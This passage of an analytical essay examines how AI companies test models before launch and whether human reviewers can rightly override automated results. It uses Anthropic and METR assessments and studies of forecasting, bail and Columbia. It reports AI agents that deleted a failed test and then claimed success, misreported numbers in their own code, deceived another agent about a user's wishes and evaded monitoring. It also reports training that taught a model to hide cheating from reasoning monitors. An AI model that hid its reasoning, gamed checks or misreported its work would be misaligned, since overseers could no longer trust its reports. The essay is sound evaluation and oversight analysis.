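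Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true purpose substantially raised their success rate, and giving a false purpose lowered it. For example, a model that believes it is being tested for persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary use.

This may also explain part of peralice's result. The added line stated that Fable 5.2 was in a benchmark and that the benchmark measured behavior, which is a strong hint about its purpose. On this reading, both experiments suggest that a model's guess about a test's purpose matters more than its awareness of being tested. This is a conjecture, because the experiments used different models and tasks.

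Anthropic has been less worried about evaluation awareness than METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it wrote that evaluation awareness had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects", though it considered the trend worth watching. In its August risk report, it listed as a limitation the possibility that awareness was more common than it believed. According to the LessWrong post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR named evaluation awareness as its primary concern about the alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, and was uncertain whether to accept the claim that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals.

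The disagreement over direction is the hardest part to account for in a launch decision. If tests always made models look 20% better than they are, a company could correct for it. But OpenAI's tests made models look worse and other tests made them look better, so a reviewer cannot apply a standard correction. Comparing test results with behavior in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do routinely, would measure the gap for a particular model. However, this requires data from real use, which a first-of-kind product does not have before launch.

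### Lenient judges and misleading measures

Automated tests also rely on software to grade the results. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to do so.

This bias did not affect the audit of Mythos 5.1, because Mythos 5 was the judge. It would matter if Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to judge a later model. If the bias favored every Claude model equally, it would largely cancel out in comparisons between them, which are the main purpose of the scores, but it would still distort comparisons with a rival's model or with a fixed score required for launch. Anthropic can hide the author's name from the judge, though the judge might still favor a familiar writing style.

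A measure can also improve while what it is meant to track gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Many monitoring systems read this reasoning because a model's plans to cheat often appear there.

According to passages of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

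The table applies these figures to a model that takes 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training. It treats the 26% rise in signs of cheating as a 26% rise in cheating, which is only an approximation.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

Anyone who judged only by the model's written reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. In this example, cheating actually rose by a quarter, and hidden cheating quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

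The run was small, and Google did not use it for any product. Google presents it as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. It also resembles the GPT-4o case, because in both, training rewarded something that the company was also using as evidence. Reviewers can ask about this before a launch without knowing what fault to expect. If training rewarded better scores on a measure, an improvement in those scores is weak evidence, and reviewers need another measure that played no part in training.

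Automated tests sometimes miss a capability because no benchmark for it exists yet. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has an exceptional ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, which could make the model harder to monitor. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability came later.

### Faults that people would have missed

These failures have to be weighed against what people could have found without the software, because some faults are far too rare to find by hand. Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single responses) that Anthropic monitored automatically. A person reading a random sample would have to read more than 10,000 completions, on average, to find one case. At a minute each, that would take over 160 hours. For the rarest types, at under 0.001%, it would take more than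 1,600 hours, or about ten months of full-time work.

In one of those cases, the model told another AI agent that a user had personally written a set of comments and wanted them posted, when the user had written none of them. A separate automated safeguard blocked the command. The 0.01% figure includes only the cases the monitoring caught, and nobody knows how many it missed. But without the monitoring, Anthropic would probably have launched the model unaware of these cases.

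Other faults are common enough that people encounter them, but easy to overlook. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analyzed 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had finished converting the whole set. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion, but a developer who read only its summary would have had no reason to doubt the claim.

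People can also dismiss a correct warning. On peralice's full benchmark, Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most tasks, and its average cheating rate of about 10% was a third of the next-best model's. peralice skimmed the transcripts that the automated grader had marked as cheating, found the model's explanations convincing and suspected that the grader had a bug. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because Fable 5.2 had misreported numbers in its own code by enough to change what its solutions did. A reviewer who could waive the grader's warning but only had time to skim would have cleared the model.

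## How Anthropic decides when its tests no longer settle the question

Anthropic's tests of whether a model could take over AI research became saturated in 2026. Its tests on biological weapons still help to tell models apart, but the company doesn't think they can settle the question alone. In both areas, the verdict now depends heavily on the judgment of people who have worked with the model. Other evaluators have similar trouble. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

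### Whether a model can replace researchers

Anthropic has a threshold for automated research because very fast progress in weapons or in AI itself could threaten international security. A model crosses the threshold for AI research if it meets either of two conditions:

- **Substitution:** the model could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
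- **Acceleration:** AI progress speeds up dramatically, for reasons that probably have to do with automating AI research.

Anthropic used to rely partly on automated tests of research tasks. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of these tests, and the company did not run them for Mythos 5.1. In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic called its own use of the model "the most significant factor". Staff had worked with Mythos 5.1 extensively before its release, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. It often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how much of a task it had finished and ignored important instructions. Sometimes it kept repeating an action that wasn't working.

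This is relevant evidence, since daily research includes long, messy tasks that a short test can't reproduce. But outsiders can do little to check it. In April, Anthropic included three excerpts showing where an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, fell short of the company's researchers. The September card described the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 only in general terms.

Staff experience is also much better evidence of whether a model can replace a researcher than of how much it speeds up research. A model can be far from replacing a researcher and still make a whole team much faster. People who correct the model's mistakes every day know a lot about its limits, but they can't tell from that whether the company's overall progress has doubled.

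### The measurements behind the staff's view

Anthropic has one test of whether a model could substitute for its staff that models have not saturated. In this test, CoBench, a model gets the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Another model compares its answer with the real cause. Anthropic thinks a full substitute would score at least 85%, and possibly much more. Mythos 5.1 scored lower, which the company counts as further evidence that the model is not a substitute.

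The 85% mark is valuable because Anthropic committed to it before any model reached it. Although a score of 80% would be evidence against substitution, a score of 90% would not establish it.

Staff also disagreed with the CoBench result that placed Mythos 5.1 slightly below Opus 5. They found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the lower score might be an artifact, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations. Staff therefore rated the new model as more capable than its score indicated, which would be unexpected if they were looking for an excuse to release it.

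To assess whether progress is accelerating, Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, Opus 5 scored 160.73 and Mythos 5 scored 159.46. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 ran from 158.20 to 169.00, so the order of the three models is uncertain. Anthropic was more interested in how fast scores rose over time. Scores had jumped with Mythos Preview, and the company concluded that this had raised the trend line once without making later progress faster.

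Anthropic keeps many of its other indicators of acceleration secret. It reported that they showed no sustained twofold speedup attributable to AI, but warned that they lag behind events, so it would struggle to measure a very recent change. It had already said in August that it had become less confident, because its most concrete tests had saturated and it was seeing early signs of a possible speedup.

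METR also examined Mythos 5.1 before its release and had access to it for ten business days. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. The model did very well in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where feedback is clear and plentiful. It remained below expert level in open-ended research and conceptual argument, which require more judgment. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

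METR's conclusion agrees with Anthropic's finding but is only partly independent of it. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, and the researcher it interviewed had noticed the same weakness in judgment. METR also said it was not verifying compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

### Whether progress had already doubled

METR then studied acceleration in much more depth. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The table gives the assessment's main estimates, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimates compare recent progress with the rate before October 2025.

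| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

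Whether these figures cross the threshold depends on how one reads it. In September, Anthropic was looking for a twofold acceleration attributable to AI. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone has raised the pace to roughly

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times

which is below two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads the company's July 2026 policy differently. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI automation be a plausible cause. On that reading, the total matters rather than AI's exact share of it, and Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

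Cotra also estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Models improve because researchers find better methods and because the company uses more computing power to train them. If each supplied half of the old pace and only the methods now improve faster, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. Finding better methods takes labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes 3² = 9 times the labor.

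Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 as the easy ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times. These numbers are very uncertain, but they show why the staff's main observation, that no model is close to replacing them, can't rule out acceleration. The company could still have crossed the threshold if models make the staff ten times as productive.

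Anthropic was less sure in private than in public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public Risk Report in August described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

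Cotra notes that in early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Days later, it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model did not cross the threshold. Mowshowitz cited METR's new estimate and accused the company of gaslighting its readers.

Anthropic had explained its reasoning in the system cards for earlier models. In April it attributed Mythos Preview's unusual gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research, but it was less confident in its conclusion about the threshold than it had been for any previous model. In September it reasoned that there had been no sustained doubling attributable to AI and that the model was not close to replacing its staff.

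METR's findings somewhat support the argument about causes, since METR thinks factors other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The idea of a single jump has less support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump fits the scores of public models but not those of Anthropic's unreleased ones. Mowshowitz also notes that the estimated speedup had been rising, from at least 1.5 times in the card for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the card for Haiku, a smaller model, and then to METR's 1.9.

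Anthropic can defend a strict reading of its threshold while the estimate stays slightly below two. But the threshold is meant to give early warning. If the company waits until it is certain that progress has doubled and that AI is the cause, the warning may come months after the doubling because its indicators lag.

### Expert panels on biology

Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Mythos 5.1 scored above the levels Anthropic considers notable on both automated tests for this threshold, and matched top human performers on one. Anthropic still decided that the model had not crossed the threshold.

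Anthropic relied on people who had worked with the model. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, made overly optimistic plans and sometimes misrepresented published research in ways that only a specialist would notice. Anthropic treats its tests as necessary but not sufficient, so a high score alone was never supposed to decide the matter. The decision still resembles a waiver, because people cleared a model whose test scores looked worrying.

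The three chemists disagreed sharply. On the scale from 0 to 4, two gave ratings that corresponded to a 3 and one gave a 0. The average, 2, would be a misleading measure of danger. If two experts got valuable help and one got none, the difference may lie in how they used the model, and a company has to plan for skilled users.

In this case the disagreement didn't affect the decision. The threshold corresponds roughly to the top of the scale, and no expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist. If a later panel splits between 4 and 0, Anthropic will need a rule for whose rating counts, and it should choose that rule before seeing the ratings.

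Another exercise gave more reason for concern. Five biologists, each working with an expert in language models, planned a defense against a crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepted that generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, but thought specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical details that others missed.

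In the November card for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz quotes these results and asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

Without such a number, the staff can compare each model with the one before and never make a decision that looks wrong, even if ten modest improvements add up to a dangerous ability. NASA's engineers came to accept O-ring damage in much the same way. A fixed number would show the accumulated change, but it would not help with a sudden breakthrough, which Mowshowitz doubts these methods would catch in advance.

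### A model that checks the staff's account

Anthropic also uses Claude to check what people have written. For example, Claude Mythos 5 pointed out omissions in the draft alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1. The August Risk Report has a similar section in which Claude reviews Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk.

This makes it harder to leave an awkward finding out of the published account. A reviewer who can read both versions of a document could also flag the kind of difference Brinsa describes, where the company expressed more doubt in private than in public. But a faithful summary of a mistaken discussion would pass the check. Anthropic also decides what the reviewer can read, and a Claude reviewer may share the blind spots of the model being assessed.

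### What would count against a staff judgment

A judgment that a model "does not seem close" to replacing researchers is hard to refute, because nobody has set a threshold for what counts as too close. Anthropic could make it testable by having researchers predict, before they try a new model, which of their current tasks it will fail. If they name 50 tasks and the model completes 35 of them without help, they have underestimated it. The company could also give senior staff a set of unsigned research plans and ask which ones a model wrote.

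Staff can misjudge a model's benefits as well as its limits. In April, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. METR suspected that this was too high. Anthropic estimated that the model made overall progress less than twice as fast. The staff's and Anthropic's estimates can both be right, because under Cotra's assumptions four times the labor would only double the pace at which researchers find better methods, and the contribution from computing power would stay the same. Still, if staff estimates of how much the model helps need an outside check, so do staff judgments of what it can't do.

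METR has criticized Anthropic's evidence on this subject before. In February, the company argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported that claim.

### The company's interest in the answer

The staff who judge a model work for the company that wants to sell it, and crossing a threshold can bring stricter requirements. Anthropic has still sometimes acted against its commercial interest. In April it withheld Mythos Preview from general release, mainly because of the model's ability to attack computer systems, and noted that its policy on catastrophic risks did not require it to do so. It also restricted the use of Mythos 5 and 5.1 for some biological research, although it had not found that either model crossed the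 higher biology threshold.

These cases show that the company can use its discretion to be more cautious than its rules require. But in the disputes over automated research, METR found in both February and August that the company's conclusions were more reassuring than the evidence justified, although in August it agreed that the risk was low. Two reviews are too few to establish a bias, but an honest employee who hopes to see a model released could easily interpret an ambiguous result in favor of release.

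The company also has reasons to publicize a model's strengths in more detail than its weaknesses. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the models designed three working electronic devices and helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Both claims could be true of a model that can't replace a researcher. But the announcement gives customers specific successes, while the September card described the previous model's failures only in outline.

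Outside review is the obvious remedy, but Anthropic has so far controlled much of what reviewers can publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that the company could have redacted or vetoed the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the later study of acceleration, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers.

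That is a reasonable motive, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could speed up research elsewhere. But withholding the evidence leaves the public unable to judge whether METR or Anthropic has read it correctly. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. After METR published its study, Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence from Anthropic. Legislators or a regulator could examine it in confidence, which would address the company's worry about rivals.

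## Whether people judge new cases better

When automated tests miss a new risk, people may be no more likely to catch it. The studies by Meehl, Grove and others compared experts and formulas working separately, but a launch reviewer usually sees the machine's result and then decides whether to override it. In studies of such decisions in companies, courts and child welfare, people on average gained little by overriding the machine and often did worse, though some kinds of override helped a lot. Most of this evidence comes from repeated decisions, so it applies only indirectly to first-of-kind launches.

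### How often overrides help

Many companies forecast sales with software and let managers change the result. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, the managers' changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

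Fildes and Goodwin (2007) offer an explanation in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. Managers who make a large change to a forecast can expect awkward questions if it goes wrong, so they usually have solid information, such as news of a coming promotion. Small changes are often based on little evidence. Upward changes are prone to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

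*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier analysis of the same project, shows how often managers at the three manufacturers moved a forecast in the right direction. The table groups their changes by size relative to the software's forecast.

| Direction of change | Smaller half of changes | Larger half of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | 55% | 74% |
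| Downward | 63% | 79% |

The small upward changes were right little more often than a coin toss would be. Downward changes cut the average error from 47% of actual sales to 27%. Upward changes raised it from 29% to 40%, mainly because some were far too optimistic. Overall, the changes reduced the average error by only 3.6 percentage points.

This gives some support for letting people veto a launch but not waive a warning. A manager who raises a forecast is more hopeful than the software, like an executive who waives a bad test result, and one who lowers a forecast is more cautious. The comparison is loose because these managers were predicting sales of familiar products and learned the result within weeks.

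At the fourth company, a retailer, upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin scored the forecasters as if they were predicting the most likely demand, when they were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. Vetoes are easy to misjudge in the same way. A reviewer who blocks launches that each have a 5% chance of disaster will look wrong 19 times out of 20, even if every veto was sensible.

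Managers did no better in later data. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that their changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products.

Judges did worse than the managers. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm estimates the risk that defendants will miss court or commit a new crime if released before trial. Judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases. They rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain.

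A judge can reduce misconduct simply by releasing fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate those outcomes from the records of more lenient judges.

The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often, but seemed to make better use of information it didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances,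 while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

The weaker judges also overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants. An AI company's reviewers could make the same mistake after a scandal at a rival, by blocking a product only because it resembles the one in the news.

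The results come from one city, where the judges had a narrow legal goal and usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they may not apply to slower decisions. But the study is a reason not to assume that experienced professionals know when to overrule a machine, and a company can't easily tell whether its reviewers are in the 90% or the 10%.

### Catching errors in the tool itself

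In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began using a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20. For some of the highest-risk cases, a worker who didn't want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong information into the tool, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

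In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked how workers had responded to the faulty ones. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They were also more willing to reject false alarms, investigating 57% of the cases that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation by mistake, compared with 66% of all the cases it marked.

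The workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high, and they still followed more than half of the mistaken instructions to investigate. Many of the errors were mild, and a "correct" score means only what the tool would have shown without the fault. There is some further evidence that the workers were right, though. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services in more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

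The workers had two advantages that a company could give its launch reviewers. They could hear the original call and look up the family's correct records, so they didn't depend on the score. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who started later would do as well. A company that automates its reviews may face the same question within a few years, when most of its reviewers have never judged a launch without a score.

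The study is good evidence that people with access to the underlying data can catch a broken test. It is weaker evidence about first-of-kind risks, because the workers were correcting a wrong number in a familiar type of case. For a new AI product, the data that would reveal the problem may not exist yet.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision.

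Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. On average, combinations of people and AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

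One set of experiments shows the contrast clearly, because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had no sound basis for overruling the AI.

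The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that powers chatbots, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and had included 420 papers by October 2026. The results were similar to those of the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but did 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure relies on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, as the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now out of date.

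These averages are a poor guide to a particular launch. Whether adding people helps depends on whether people or machines are better at finding the product's faults, and nobody knows that in advance for a first-of-kind product. The studies also measure general performance, but in a launch review some mistakes matter much more than others. Suppose 20 of 1,000 launches are dangerous. An AI reviewer misses 4 of them and wrongly blocks 50 harmless launches, making 54 mistakes. Adding a human veto cuts the misses to 2 but raises the wrongly blocked launches to 100. The total nearly doubles to 102 mistakes, even though half as many dangerous products get through.

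Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having a person check the AI's whole verdict. In the 2026 analysis, teams of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found just three experiments that had divided the work in advance. A company could try this by having software check thousands of transcripts for known faults while people look for uses and harms that no test covers.

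### Too much trust and too little

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two forms of automation bias in their review of earlier research. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a mistaken recommendation despite evidence against it. A launch committee makes the first kind of error if it approves a dangerous model because it passed every test, and the second if it blocks a safe model because of a faulty test.

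Researchers have found that pilots in highly automated cockpits can trust the automation too much, a tendency called automation bias that tends to get worse when a task is complex or time is short. People can also show algorithm aversion, in which they stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, studies of automation bias mostly involve diagnosis, such as finding a fault that already exists, while studies of aversion mostly involve predictions about the future. A launch review requires both diagnosis and prediction, so reviewers may be too ready to believe a test that finds no fault in a model and too ready to dismiss a forecast of how people will misuse it.

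People may also follow a recommendation they don't fully trust because it protects them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks the recommendations reduced the judges' liability for mistakes. A manager could approve a model that passed its tests for the same reason, and training that manager to be more skeptical of tests would help little.

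*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that greater accountability did not make bail judges more accurate, although some earlier research had found that it reduced automation bias. Judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then went back to normal soon afterward. Defendant misconduct hardly changed. Public scrutiny might likewise make a launch committee more cautious without making it better at telling dangerous products from safe ones.

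### The damage to Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers had to assess a strike unlike any they had seen, and they set aside warnings from two mathematical models. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, killing all seven people aboard.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) describes the first model, Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Engineers normally used it for small pieces of ice. The table compares the conditions for which they had validated it with their estimates for the foam.

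| | Validated range | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam's density and speed were ordinary, but it was 400 times larger than the largest test piece. In Crater's equation, the depth of the damage is proportional to the diameter of the debris, and nobody had tested whether this held for such large pieces. The engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here.

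Crater predicted a hole deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The engineers discounted this because the model didn't account for the stronger lower layer of each tile, and because it had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces. The first reason was sound physics, but it gave them no way to calculate how much to reduce the estimate. The second was a mistake because, if the foam was too large for Crater to predict the damage reliably, they couldn't assume that it would still overestimate it.

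Crater predicted damage to the tiles, but the board found that the foam critically damaged the wing's leading edge, which is made of a different material, according to findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now. A second model, which engineers had calibrated with ice, predicted that debris would break through that material at angles above 15 degrees. In one of the engineers' scenarios, the foam struck the leading edge at 21 degrees, but they judged that it would not penetrate because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody analyzed the leading edge further.

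Columbia is therefore a strong counterexample to the idea that people can be relied on to correct a model outside its range. But it doesn't show that the people involved should have believed the models, since CAIB considered both poorly suited to the case. They needed better evidence, and several of them knew it. The board's account of the flight, also carried by Spaceflight Now, records three requests for images of the damaged wing, none of which succeeded.

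One manager told the engineers that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". But the engineers needed the images to show that the damage was serious enough to qualify. A tile specialist who was not an expert on the leading edge reassured senior managers.

A company can easily repeat this pattern. Suppose a model that works alone for a month gets a worrying score on a test designed for short conversations. Staff may be right that the test doesn't fit, but that justifies building a better one before launch rather than assuming the true risk is lower.

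### What makes an override useful

The clearest condition for a useful override is that the person has relevant information that the tool lacks. The sales managers knew about promotions, the call workers had heard the calls and the best judges noticed useful details about defendants. Launch reviewers often have such information, especially if they have worked with the model for weeks or know the place where people will use it. This condition may hold more often for first-of-kind launches than for routine ones, because the tests leave out more of what matters.

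But extra information helps only if people know what it means. All the bail judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but most used it badly. The GPT-4o testers also noticed something real but couldn't say what it was.

Feedback on past overrides is much harder to get for launches. Suppose a reviewer judges ten major launches and is right about seven. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 17% of the time, so this record is weak evidence of good judgment. If the reviewer were right about 28 out of 40, the chance would fall to about 1%, but a company with four major launches a year would need ten years to reach 40. Even then, it would have to know what would have happened if it had released the products it blocked. Angelova and colleagues could estimate such missing outcomes because many judges handled similar cases, but a company may have only one committee and no two similar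 launches.

A veto can produce feedback if the company uses the delay to investigate, because it may find the fault or rule it out. A waiver is less informative because a dangerous product can do well for months before anything goes wrong. Companies could also test their reviewers on models in which other staff have planted faults. This would show whether reviewers can find the kinds of faults that staff thought to plant, but not whether they can foresee new ones.

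Feedback doesn't always change behavior, either. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which people kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed them that their changes were making the forecasts less accurate and costing them money.

Time is the easiest condition for AI companies to meet, since they make few major launches. But extra time helps only if reviewers can use it to learn something, for example by running a new test, consulting a specialist or trying the product with a small group of users. Columbia's engineers had two weeks and spent much of it refining estimates they knew were uncertain without images.

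The evidence that requiring people to state a reason improves their overrides is weaker. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording the reason for every change to a forecast and reviewing it after large errors. In their survey, 69% of companies said they recorded reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively, so Fildes and Goodwin could not measure the benefit. Columbia's engineers were wrong to discount Crater even though they had clear reasons for doing so.

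A stated reason is useful mainly because other people can check it. An independent reviewer checking the engineers' claim that Crater overestimated damage would naturally have asked whether anyone had tested Crater on large pieces of foam. But requiring every veto to survive that kind of questioning would recreate NASA's demand for a "mandatory need", because the person raising the concern may need the delay to find the evidence. A short hold should require only a specific worry and a plan for investigating it, and extending the hold should require stronger evidence.

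## Whether a first-of-kind case can be recognized in time

A reviewer can only pause a launch that reaches them. In a company that makes thousands of changes a year, a form or a program usually determines which cases people see. Its mistakes are hard to spot because nobody examines the cases it clears. If it often classifies new products as routine, giving people the final say over new products will achieve little.

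### How many new cases slip through

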